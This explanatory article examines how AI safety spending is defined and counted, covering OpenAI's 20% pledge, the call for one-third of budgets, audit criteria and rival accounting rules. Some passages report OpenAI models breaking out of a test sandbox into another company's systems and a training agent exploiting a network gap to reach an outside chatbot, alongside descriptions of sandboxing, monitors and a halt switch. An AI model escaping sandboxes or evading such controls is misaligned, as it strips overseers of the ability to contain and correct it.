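# What counts as AI safety spending: classifying preference training, evaluations, security and other dual-purpose work

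## What a safety spending figure is and why its boundary matters

AI safety spending is the money, computing power and staff time that a developer or funder of artificial intelligence puts into reducing the harm that AI systems could do. It usually appears in public as a percentage: a company announces that some share of its computing power will go to safety, or a group of scientists calls for some share of research budgets to go there. Such a percentage is a safety share, and the formula is short:

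safety share = resources counted as safety work ÷ a stated total

Deciding what to count as safety spending is much harder than dividing it by total spending. Much of the work that makes an AI system less dangerous also makes it more capable or a better product, or protects property that its owner would want to protect anyway. Such work is dual-purpose. If a developer spends *s* on work that serves safety alone and *m* on dual-purpose work, out of total spending *T*, it can honestly report anything from *s*/*T* to (*s* + *m*)/*T*, depending on how much of *m* it counts. When *m* is several times larger than *s*, the figure means little to a reader who does not know how much of *m* the developer counted.

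### Numerator, denominator and unit

Anyone who states a safety share has chosen which work to count as safety (the numerator), what total to divide it by (the denominator), and whether to measure in money, staff or compute, even if they don't mention these choices. Compute is the processing capacity of the chips on which developers train and run their models.

Changing the denominator can nearly double safety's share of compute, even when the compute is used in exactly the same way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how an AI company might divide its compute. It starts from a hypothetical split, not based on measurements of any actual company, of 50% for capability research (work that makes models more powerful), 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Safety research therefore takes 5% of all compute, but its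 share rises to 9% (5 parts in 55) if serving customers is excluded because it is not research.

The choice of unit matters because some work, such as a training run, mostly uses chip time, while other work, such as a biologist trying to get dangerous advice out of a model, mostly uses people's time. One OpenAI safety team had about 25 members, far less than a fifth of the company's staff, when the company had promised a fifth of its compute to the problem the team worked on. Outsiders often use headcount because they can count people from public profiles, as a March 2026 column in Mint did when it put 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies in safety roles.

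### Five activities on the boundary

Preference training means training a model on judgments of which outputs are better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This steers the model away from harmful answers and also produces the helpful assistant that customers pay for.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a weapon. The results show the developer what precautions the model needs. They also show how capable it has become, which helps in planning the next model.

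Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It may reveal faults that ordinary testing misses and also help engineers build a stronger model.

Model weight security protects a trained model's parameters, or weights, from theft. A thief could run the model without any safeguards, so protecting the weights benefits the public, but they are also among the company's most valuable trade secrets.

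Content moderation means finding and blocking harmful requests and answers while a model is in use. Developers often do it with a safeguard classifier, a separate model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Moderation protects people from misuse and the company from scandal, lawsuits and the loss of customers.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The best-known promise to devote a share of resources to safety came in July 2023, when OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). This is the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. OpenAI set up a team to work on it, led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment.

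The promise was 20% of the compute that OpenAI had secured by that date, so it would not grow with the company. If a company's compute doubled every year, for example, a fifth of its 2023 compute would equal a tenth of its compute in 2024, a twentieth in 2025 and a fortieth in 2026. A reader who remembers the promise as "20% of OpenAI's compute" therefore remembers a much larger promise than OpenAI made.

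The schedule was also unspecified. Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, and one said nobody had ever set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could mean 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the remaining 14% to 17% in the last.

Kahn's sources agreed that the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They said leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including requests for the extra capacity that OpenAI's researchers could seek between quarterly budgets. After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI disbanded the team that month. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The evidence about the team is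 fairly strong because, although Kahn's sources were anonymous, there were several of them and Leike's account is consistent with theirs.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the pledge did not clearly cover only the team. The 2023 announcement called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" and added that many other teams would contribute, all the way to deployment. Also, if the schedule left most of the compute to the fourth year, that compute would not be due until July 2027.

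Meanwhile OpenAI's description of the work grew broader. In July 2024 US senators asked the company, in the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, how it would dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that it would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted that the commitment was to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Safety Updates* (2024). In thirteen months, the work counted toward the same 20% had widened from one research problem to anything at OpenAI that someone might call a safety effort. A company can meet the last version far more easily than the first,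 and might do so without reallocating any computing resources.

### The call for one-third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), written by 25 researchers and published in *Science* in May 2024, made the most prominent demand for a safety share. It called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to a list of technical challenges and to "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", and described this as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". But if a research budget is split only between safety and capabilities, a third for safety leaves twice as much for capabilities. Either "comparable" is meant loosely, or some of the budget belongs to neither category.

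To show that safety lags, they used yet another unit, citing an estimate that 1–3% of AI publications are on safety. A share of papers cannot be compared with a share of budgets unless we know what each kind of paper costs.

The call for one-third and OpenAI's one-fifth have different denominators: the third is a share of research, and the fifth is a share of all compute. In Gan's split, customers use 45% of the company's compute and research gets the other 55%. If the company raised safety to 20% of all its compute by cutting capability research, safety would have 36% of research compute. Measured in compute, that would satisfy the call for one-third.

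So much for the totals. What each numerator would have taken in has to be pieced together from the two texts, since neither defines safety spending:

| Activity | OpenAI's pledge, 2023 wording | One-third call of Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Unclear | Not named |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Not named | Included |
| Interpretability | Included | Included |
| Model weight security | Not named | Absent from the research list; a measure for governments to require |
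| Content moderation | Apparently excluded: work on misuse was additional | Not named; perhaps "ethical use" |

Only interpretability clearly falls within both. Preference training is hard to classify under the OpenAI pledge. The company's announcement named RLHF as one of its current techniques for aligning AI, then said that current techniques would not scale to superintelligence. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) noted that training with human feedback had been one of three pillars of the work of Leike's earlier alignment team, most of whose members moved to the new one. Someone at OpenAI could have cited that history to count RLHF towards the 20%, or the announcement to exclude it.

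The two numerators also differ outside the five activities. Bengio and colleagues include reducing bias on their list, whereas OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its work on bias and discrimination, among other things. Bengio and colleagues also list robustness, meaning reliable behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but they observe that some aspects of it improve as models get bigger. A company that trains a bigger model therefore gains some robustness as a by-product, and hardly anyone would want to count the cost of that training run as safety spending.

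### What an auditor would need

Accountants face the problem of undefined measures when they check figures outside the financial statements, such as a company's claims about sustainable development. Under *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for this work from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), an accountant may normally take on such a check only if the criteria, meaning the benchmarks used for measurement, are suitable and the intended readers can see them. Suitable criteria have five qualities, and each applies directly to safety spending.

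- Relevance: the resulting information helps its readers to make decisions. Whoever defines safety spending should first settle which decision the figure is for, such as whether a regulator can rely on a developer's promises.
- Completeness: the information omits nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions. The definition should cover the denominator, the unit and the period, and should settle how to treat each dual-purpose activity.
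- Reliability: different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. Two accountants with the same ledger and the same list of projects should arrive at nearly the same share.
- Neutrality: the information is free from bias. A developer should not be able to place the line where its share looks largest, nor a critic where it looks smallest.
- Understandability: the intended readers can understand the result. A senator should be able to tell whether the 20% includes content moderation.

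"Safety efforts across the entire company" would fail on reliability, and the IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. The one-third call comes closer because it lists its subjects. But those subjects are research problems, so an accountant would still need a rule for assigning the salaries, chips and contracts in a ledger to them.

The IAASB accepts that criteria may suit one group of readers and not another, so a regulator and the general public might need different definitions of safety spending. It also lets an accountant check part of a subject when suitable criteria exist only for that part, so a developer could have its interpretability spending verified before anyone agreed on whether RLHF counts.

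The five qualities do not determine a single definition, because they can conflict and how much weight each gets is a matter of professional judgment. For example, a rule that splits projects may be closer to what a reader wants to know, but accountants are likely to apply it less consistently than a cruder rule that counts every project whole, since two of them may split the same project differently.

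### The rival rules

There are five competing rules for deciding what counts as safety spending. Under the inclusive rule, a developer counts all work that makes an AI system safer, whatever else the work does. Under the main-purpose rule, it assigns each project entirely to safety or to capability according to the project's main aim, with a stated rule for ties. Under apportionment, it splits the cost of dual-purpose work between its purposes by a stated weight. Under the extra-cost method, it counts only what it spent beyond the cost of doing the same job without the safety aim. Under the strict rule, it excludes any work that also advances capability by more than a minimal amount. Capability spillover is the gain in what models can do that results from safety work. Gan cites possible spillover as one reason why an outsider who can see how much compute a company uses may still struggle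 to enforce a safety share.

These rules differ on two questions. The first is whether purpose or effect decides what counts. Suppose a team sets out to stop a model from giving advice on weapons, and the training also makes the model more useful at everything else. The team's purpose was safety, but the work affected both safety and capability. The main-purpose rule and the extra-cost method depend on what the developer was trying to do. The inclusive and strict rules depend on what the work did, the inclusive rule on whether it reduced risk and the strict rule on whether it increased capability.

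The rules also differ in how they treat mixed work. The inclusive rule counts its full cost, while the strict rule excludes it once the capability gain is more than minimal. The main-purpose rule counts all or none of the cost, so a small change in how a manager describes a large project can move its entire cost into or out of the total. Apportionment and the extra-cost method count part of the cost, which someone has to estimate. Apportionment also requires another choice between purpose and effect, because the share can be based on either.

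## The case for counting all work that makes AI systems safer

The inclusive rule is close to how people in the field already define AI safety. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), something like this definition appears throughout safety researchers' discussions: AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. That covers theoretical work on those harms, experiments to understand current systems, and experiments on preventing the harm they might do. The definition doesn't depend on what else the research achieves. Training a model to refuse to help with a bomb protects the public just as much if customers also prefer the new model.

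Definitions of this kind still differ in scope. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, writes of "unintended behavior" in machine learning systems, while Wikipedia's entry also mentions misuse. A model that gives a poisoner a recipe may be doing what its builders intended, which was to answer questions, so a filter that blocks the request fits Wikipedia's definition better than the Center's. Both definitions describe a field of study, but supporters of the inclusive rule extend the idea to everything a developer pays for, including moderators, security guards and chips.

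### Safety work inside ordinary engineering

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made the case for a wide count when they responded to an outside estimate of their safety staff, which a Bloomberg Opinion columnist had requested for a column republished by Mint. Anthropic replied that all its key teams did safety work, which was "not siloed into one function". Google DeepMind said it had "an extensive team contributing to it across the company", and OpenAI said it had large and growing teams working on safety. All three called the estimate too low, but none gave its own figure, so an outsider can't tell how many people the estimate missed.

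Anthropic also said that the estimate understated "the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI". This claim is narrower, because an engineer who spends one day a week on safety belongs to a key team that does safety work, but reducing risk is not really that engineer's day job.

Companies benefit from a higher count, but they also have a good argument for it. Suppose two developers each devote the equivalent of 50 full-time staff to safety. One has a department of 50 people who inspect models shortly before release. The other has 200 engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safety while they build the systems. A count of dedicated teams gives 50 for the first developer and zero for the second. If regulators or journalists rewarded the higher figure, the second developer's easiest response would be to move its safety work into a separate department, whether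 or not its models became safer.

OpenAI's recent engineering shows why a developer might want safety work spread across its teams. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then raised the security standards for the environments in which it trains and tests models, which it said that August took "substantial engineering work". It also built a system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains that the switch is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write an off switch into a particular program. A safety department working apart from the infrastructure engineers would have had trouble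 building such a switch.

Even OpenAI's dedicated safety staff are spread across several teams. OpenAI (2025) described a preparedness team that forecasts dangerous capabilities, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that watch how people use the models and report what they learn to the researchers.

A count of dedicated teams is therefore too low, but that doesn't mean a developer should count the full cost of everything those teams' colleagues do. In the example of the 200 engineers, time sheets would give the correct figure of 50 staff-years. The inclusive rule is needed only where nobody can separate the safety work from the rest, as when a single training run makes a model both safer and more useful.

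In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called it "a false dichotomy" to talk about safety and capabilities separately, because the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The next sentence said that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase. Tracking that ratio requires separating the two at least roughly. OpenAI could measure results instead of budgets, but it would still need to decide which results counted as safety progress and which as capability progress.

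### Safety that customers want

The second argument for the inclusive rule is that a safety method prevents harm only if developers use it, and they are more likely to use one that also improves the product. Preference training is the usual example of such a method. A method that made a model safer but slower and less helpful might never be used outside research. It would be odd to count that method as safety spending and exclude one used in every conversation just because it also appeals to customers.

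Economics partly supports this. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market forces already encourage firms to guard against small risks and accidents involving their products. A customer who gets hurt, or reads about someone who did, can buy from a competitor. Market forces do much less to prevent catastrophes that harm third parties. Trout also expects AI companies to spend too little on safety research because much of its cost comes up front and rivals share the benefits.

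So customer demand is a poor reason to disqualify a method, but the source of the demand still matters to anyone reading the total. Suppose a company spends $30 million more on making its assistant tactful with distressed users, which customers notice, and $10 million less on preventing its use in a biological attack, which they don't. Its inclusive total rises by $20 million. That total accurately measures how much safety work the company does, but the increase would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the company was neglecting the harms that markets neglect, because spending on those harms fell.

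### What developers' own policies include

Developers have also written down which measures they consider necessary, in what are known as frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer of highly capable models explains how it will test them for severe risks and what it will do about the risks it finds. Sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve policies in existence by December 2025. It identified nine common elements, four of which describe work with an obvious cost:

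| Work described in the policies | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models against misuse | 12 |
| Model weight security | 11 |
| A timetable for evaluations | 9 |
| Evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

The other five elements in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) are mostly rules and oversight, such as the capability levels at which developers take new precautions and the conditions for halting development. They probably cost little to write but could be expensive to follow.

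The policies make some of this work a condition of developing or deploying a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* likewise recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific precautions at each. A supporter of the inclusive rule can therefore argue that excluding weight security because it also protects trade secrets would leave out a precaution that eleven of twelve developers put in their safety policies.

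That is decent evidence that these activities belong somewhere in the total, but the policies would work badly as a complete definition. Interpretability was the only one of the five boundary activities clearly inside both OpenAI's 2023 pledge and the call for one-third, yet it isn't one of METR's nine elements. Preference training isn't either, although a developer could list training a model to refuse dangerous requests among its deployment safeguards. The policies also deal with what must be in place before a company develops or deploys a model further, and a precaution can be essential to safety even if the company would have paid most of its cost for other reasons.

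### OpenAI's four layers of protection

A more recent document covers a wider range of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects against its models from training to public release. It relies on four layers, so that if one fails another can prevent the harm, limit it or alert someone. All four would enter an inclusive total:

| Layer | What it does | What an inclusive total would contain |
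|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Makes the model behave as its developers intend | Training for good behaviour, and tests of that behaviour |
| Security and sandboxing | Limits the files, tools and networks a model can reach | Virtual machines, network barriers and the engineers who build them |
| Blocking safeguards | Judge requests and actions and stop dangerous ones | Safeguard classifiers and the chips they run on |
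| Monitoring and response | Finds unusual behaviour and intervenes | Automated monitors, security staff and investigations |

The balance between these safeguards changes as a model nears release. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring during research because it can't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment, classifiers and monitoring become more important once employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's source code. After public release, the company also investigates users who may be planning attacks.

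On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours. Monitoring caught what sandboxing had failed to prevent, yet a count limited to alignment research would exclude spending on both.

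OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. Its stricter demands for evidence of alignment also slow releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Such delays may be among a company's largest safety costs, but they aren't work, so even the inclusive rule doesn't obviously cover them.

Other items would be easy to include, but the amount to count would be hard to estimate. OpenAI considers its restricted-access programmes one of its protections because they reserve powerful capabilities for people it has vetted. One of these programmes offers Rosalind, a life-science model that costs three times as much as its predecessor. The vetting makes misuse less likely, but it would be hard to justify counting the whole cost of building Rosalind as safety spending.

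Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, raises a similar question. A rival can use it to copy a model without permission. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that this is a safety problem "beyond intellectual property concerns", since the copy may have the original's skill at cyberattacks without its safeguards. In an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. If those defences reduce the danger at all, the inclusive rule counts every dollar OpenAI spent on them, including whatever it would have spent anyway to keep competitors from copying its product.

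### The missing stopping point

This definition is hard to limit because almost any improvement to an AI system prevents some harm. Post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant, makes answers less offensive, less misleading and less likely to help criminals, so nearly all of it would count. Privacy controls that keep one customer's files from another and fixes that stop a hospital's software from failing also prevent harm.

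OpenAI's uses of the word "safety" show how broad the inclusive rule can become. Its 2025 description of its safety research teams also made them responsible for "robustness and reliability". OpenAI's *Safety at every step* promised to use real-world feedback to make its AI "safer and more helpful", and *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company learns about safety by releasing models and watching what happens. If we take these statements literally, serving customers is partly safety research. In Gan's hypothetical company, safety research takes 5% of compute and serving customers takes 45%, so counting both would give a safety share of 50%. OpenAI hasn't made that claim, but the inclusive rule alone gives no reason to reject it.

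Reliability work is especially hard to classify because its importance to safety may become clear only later. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents used an internal service for storing software components as a message board and as a route to the internet. The service became unstable and went down on 4 July, and the company began treating the problem as a security incident the next day. An engineer investigating the outage would have been doing routine maintenance until then and safety work afterwards.

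### Tying the rule to a published list of risks

The best reply is to count only work that reduces a risk on a list the developer published before the year began. For each project, the developer would state which listed risk the work reduced and how.

One suitable list is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which, as quoted by METR, specifies four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. California's Senate Bill 53 sets a minimum size of harm. To count as catastrophic under that law, a risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of one of the kinds the law describes, such as expert-level help with a biological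 weapon. Developers already use these definitions. OpenAI (2026) announced a document that explains how its practices fit both sets of rules, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the Californian definition where it addresses California's law.

What counts as safety spending depends on who writes the list of risks. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not manipulation. Work against mass manipulation would count under the European list but not under OpenAI's. A developer can also revise its list. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. If a revision added a risk the company was already spending money to reduce, the share of its spending counted as safety would rise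 without any new work. Using an outside list avoids this, as does recalculating earlier years whenever the list changes.

A short list also excludes harms that many people care about. Privacy and bias aren't among the four European risks, although both fit the broad idea of reducing harms from AI systems. A developer could choose a longer list, like the one in Cohere's safety policy, which includes illegal discrimination and insecure computer code. But each addition makes more ordinary product work count as safety work again.

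A list of risks helps settle borderline cases. Suppose a team reduces the number of factual errors in a chatbot's answers. Without a list, this work counts, since a wrong dose of medicine can kill. Under the European list, most of it doesn't count, because ordinary inaccuracy isn't one of the four risks. California's threshold would also exclude it, because wrong doses given to separate patients are not a single incident with 50 victims.

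Work that reduces lying is harder to classify than work that reduces error. xAI's safety policy lists a test called MASK among its possible checks for loss of control. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie, and xAI observes that larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest. On that view, training a model not to make false statements when it has the correct information could count, while teaching it more facts would not. But a single training run may do both, and if the new facts are about pathogens, the run may increase a listed risk.

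The other team makes an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, crash less often. Fixing crashes that interrupted hotel bookings reduces no listed risk. But the fix counts if the crashes left the agent unable to respond to a command to stop, because the European definition of loss of control includes losing the ability to shut a model down reliably. OpenAI's Control Room is a clear example of this second kind of work, because frontier research models stop producing output if it fails.

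Most fixes to an agent are more general than either of these. An agent that crashes less can also work longer without a person watching, and OpenAI's framework includes long-range autonomy as something to study because it could help a model carry out a cyberattack without human direction. The same fix might make an agent easier to stop but more dangerous when nobody tries to stop it. Someone would have to judge the net effect before counting the fix as safety work, and the list includes no way to do that.

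A list of risks also doesn't change how much of a mixed project counts. If 2% of the examples in a post-training run teach a model to refuse requests about weapons, the run reduces a listed risk, so its entire cost is safety spending under the inclusive rule. A developer could make almost any large training run count as safety spending by adding a few such examples.

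## The case for sorting mixed work by main purpose or splitting its cost

Under the main-purpose rule, a post-training run with 2% refusal examples would count entirely as capability work, because the other 98% of the examples serve other purposes.

### Anthropic's 6%

In September 2026 Anthropic published a safety share that it had calculated in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how much of their research AI does, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Soni reported for Reuters that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the dates of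 the week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability and evaluation tests as examples of safety work.

Anthropic counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, and called its figures conservative for that reason. How conservative they are depends on how much work fell into that category. Suppose that 6% of research compute went mainly to safety, 10% to work that served both aims equally, and 84% mainly to capability. The safety share is 6% under Anthropic's rule, 16% if the dual-purpose work counts as safety, and 11% if that work is split evenly. A company that uses Anthropic's rule should therefore publish the amount of work that served both aims equally alongside its safety share.

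Counting evenly split projects as non-safety work also makes the safety figure more believable, because the company forgoes credit where it could most easily have claimed it. But the rule applies only to ties, so a project that is 51% about safety still counts in full.

The two percentages also limit each other if the research that AI carried out is part of the research total. Let *a* be the fraction of research compute that went to research by AI, and *h* the safety share of the remaining research compute. Then:

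0.12*a* + *h*(1 − *a*) = 0.06

Since *h* can't be negative, *a* can't be more than one half. If *a* were a quarter, safety would have taken 4% of the remaining compute. The higher share for AI-run research doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic favours safety when it assigns work to agents. According to Infobae, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. If agents mostly run smaller experiments, huge training runs would make up less of their total compute, which alone would raise safety's share.

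The press accounts don't all agree. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. The article presents two separate shares as a range and omits that they are shares of research compute. It also describes safety work in general as monitoring, which Anthropic's page treats as a separate measurement. In August, Anthropic's monitoring system screened every action of about 30,000 agents and blocked at least 21,000 of their more than one billion decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. Readers of the article could conclude that monitoring those agents takes 6% or more of all Anthropic's compute, which the figures don't show.

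Anthropic measured compute partly because outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". But Anthropic also acknowledged, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Safety's share of compute can therefore be much smaller than its share of total spending. If a company spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on research staff, and safety gets 6% of the compute and 30% of the staff budget, safety receives $36 million plus $120 million, or 15.6% of the total.

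A single week is also a short sample for work that includes long training runs. A company that starts a very large run the day after its sample ends will report a higher safety share than if it had started the run a day earlier. Anthropic plans to publish the measures regularly, which should reduce this problem.

Regular figures will need careful reading, though, because a company's safety share can rise without any additional safety work. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down. If a company halved its capability research and left its safety research unchanged, a safety share of 6% would rise to 11% (6 parts in 53 instead of 6 in 100).

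### How environmental accounts sort by purpose

Environmental statisticians already use a main-purpose rule. The UN's *SEEA Central Framework*, the international standard for measuring the environment's relationship with the economy, regroups transactions by purpose. An activity counts as environmental if its "primary purpose is to reduce or eliminate pressures on the environment" or to use natural resources more efficiently.

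The standard is being revised, and one question is how to treat secondary purposes. *Draft Guidance Note C4* (de la Fuente and Pizarro, 2025) starts from the difference between structural classifications, which describe what something is, and functional ones, which describe why someone paid for it. In an AI developer's accounts, salaries and chips are structural categories, while safety is a functional one. To calculate a safety share, the developer therefore has to re-sort its spending on salaries and chips by purpose.

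Giving each item only one purpose prevents double counting, so the categories add up to the total. Under the inclusive rule, a developer would count everything that helps safety as safety and everything that helps capability as capability, so the two shares might add up to 150%.

Governments face the same problem outside environmental policy. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, gives the example of a programme that promotes sport to improve health, which serves both health and recreation. As de la Fuente and Pizarro explain, Eurostat lets statisticians split the cost if they have physical indicators to base the split on. Otherwise they must classify the programme by its main function, and if that isn't clear, they can look at whether the health ministry or the sports ministry is paying.

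An AI developer could likewise look at which team pays for a project. That works for a biologist on a dedicated evaluation team, but it works badly for safety work done inside ordinary engineering teams. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all say that much of their safety work is done this way.

The rule can also make a field look small. De la Fuente and Pizarro put the environmental sector at around 1–2% of GDP in European accounts, and they argue that this low estimate doesn't match the importance policymakers give to the environment. Public transport reduces emissions, for example, but it isn't counted because its primary purpose is to move people. An energy ministry's subsidies for renewable power are excluded for the same reason: their primary purpose isn't environmental.

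A low figure can be correct. An estimate of how much a country spends because of the environment should exclude buses that a city would run anyway. Spending is harder to classify when a government protects a watershed precisely because doing so both preserves wildlife and helps the country adapt to climate change. Labelling the expense as one or the other misrepresents the decision. Similarly, a safety team and a product team at an AI company might jointly fund a project that neither would have paid for alone. Assigning that project a single main purpose would be partly false, although publishing a rule for ties at least lets readers know how such projects are classified.

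### Establishing what a project is for

The main-purpose rule is only as good as the evidence of purpose, because a manager can easily write "safety" on a budget proposal. Eurostat's handbook on environmental spending says that people have interpreted purpose differently. According to de la Fuente and Pizarro, the tests it lists include the stated intention, the purpose set out in legislation, the technical nature of the activity, and its presumed or real effect.

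These tests can classify the same project differently. Suppose an AI company builds an automated tester that puts thousands of questions to a model and flags bad answers. In its budget proposal, the company describes the tester as a search for dangerous behaviour. A year later, nine out of ten flagged answers turn out to be ordinary programming mistakes, which engineers use to improve the product.

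| Test of purpose | What to check | Result for the automated tester |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | The budget proposal | Safety |
| Legislation | Whether a law requires such testing to prevent harm | Safety if it does, otherwise no answer |
| Technical nature | What the tool does | Unclear, since it finds faults of every kind |
| Presumed effect | What the engineers expected it to find | Depends on their forecasts |
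| Real effect | What it found | Mainly capability |

Classifying work by its actual effect would solve the problem of false claims, but it would turn the main-purpose rule into a rule about results and penalise unsuccessful research. A team that spends a year looking for signs of deception and finds none has still spent that year on safety. The most sensible evidence for a spending figure is probably a statement of purpose that the team wrote before it received the money, together with records of what it then did.

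Such records could be fairly detailed. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing workload, which would let an auditor compare a project's label with the jobs it ran. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and expects them to monitor measures like the 6% figure. An evaluator with that access could catch a team that calls its work safety research but uses nearly all its chips to train a better coding model. It would be much harder to catch a manager who chose a project for its commercial value and described its real safety benefits accurately. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore want a definition that holds up even when companies reframe their activities.

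Honest managers can also get different totals by drawing project boundaries differently. Imagine a $100 million project with $60 million of capability work and $40 million of safety work. Under the main-purpose rule, none of it counts as safety. If the company lists the two parts as separate projects, its reported safety spending rises by $40 million, even though the work is the same.

The problem gets worse when many projects lean the same way. If ten equally expensive projects are each 30% about safety, the main-purpose rule gives a safety share of zero, and if they are each 60%, it gives 100%. The rule is reasonably accurate when most projects lean heavily towards one purpose, or when overcounting safety in some projects roughly offsets undercounting it in others.

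A developer can reduce this error by classifying the smallest pieces of work it keeps records of, such as individual computing jobs. The smaller the pieces, the closer the result comes to splitting each project's cost. But some work serves both aims at once, and dividing it more finely does not separate them.

### Splitting the cost

Apportionment gives each project a safety weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the project costs *c*, the amount that counts as safety spending is:

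safety spending = *w* × *c*

With Anthropic's treatment of ties, the main-purpose rule rounds a project's safety weight up to 1 if it is above one half and down to 0 otherwise. Supporters of apportionment can therefore argue that both rules use weights and that apportionment loses less information.

The weights used to split a cost are easiest to defend when they come from something measurable, which Eurostat calls a physical indicator. An AI developer can use hours on time sheets, hours of chip use or numbers of training examples. If 2% of the examples in a $100 million post-training run teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, splitting the cost by examples counts $2 million as safety spending.

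That may not be the right indicator. If specialist biologists wrote the refusal examples and cheaper contractors wrote the rest, the 2% might account for 10% of the labour cost. The developer could then split the labour cost by wages and the computing cost by chip-hours, so that each split reflects what was spent.

Some costs have no indicator that shows how to divide them between purposes. A sheep farmer can weigh the wool and the meat, but the weights don't determine how much of the shepherd's wages went to producing each. Similarly, when a model is trained to follow instructions more reliably, every training example may make it both safer and more useful, so any split of the training cost between the two is a convention.

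Foreign aid offers a precedent for such conventions. Under the OECD's Rio markers, donor governments score an aid project by whether climate is a principal objective, a significant one or not an objective. Climate is a principal objective if the donor wouldn't have funded the project without it, and a significant one if it matters but isn't the main reason for the project. Donors who want to report a total multiply each project's funding by a weight based on its score, but they don't all use the same weights.

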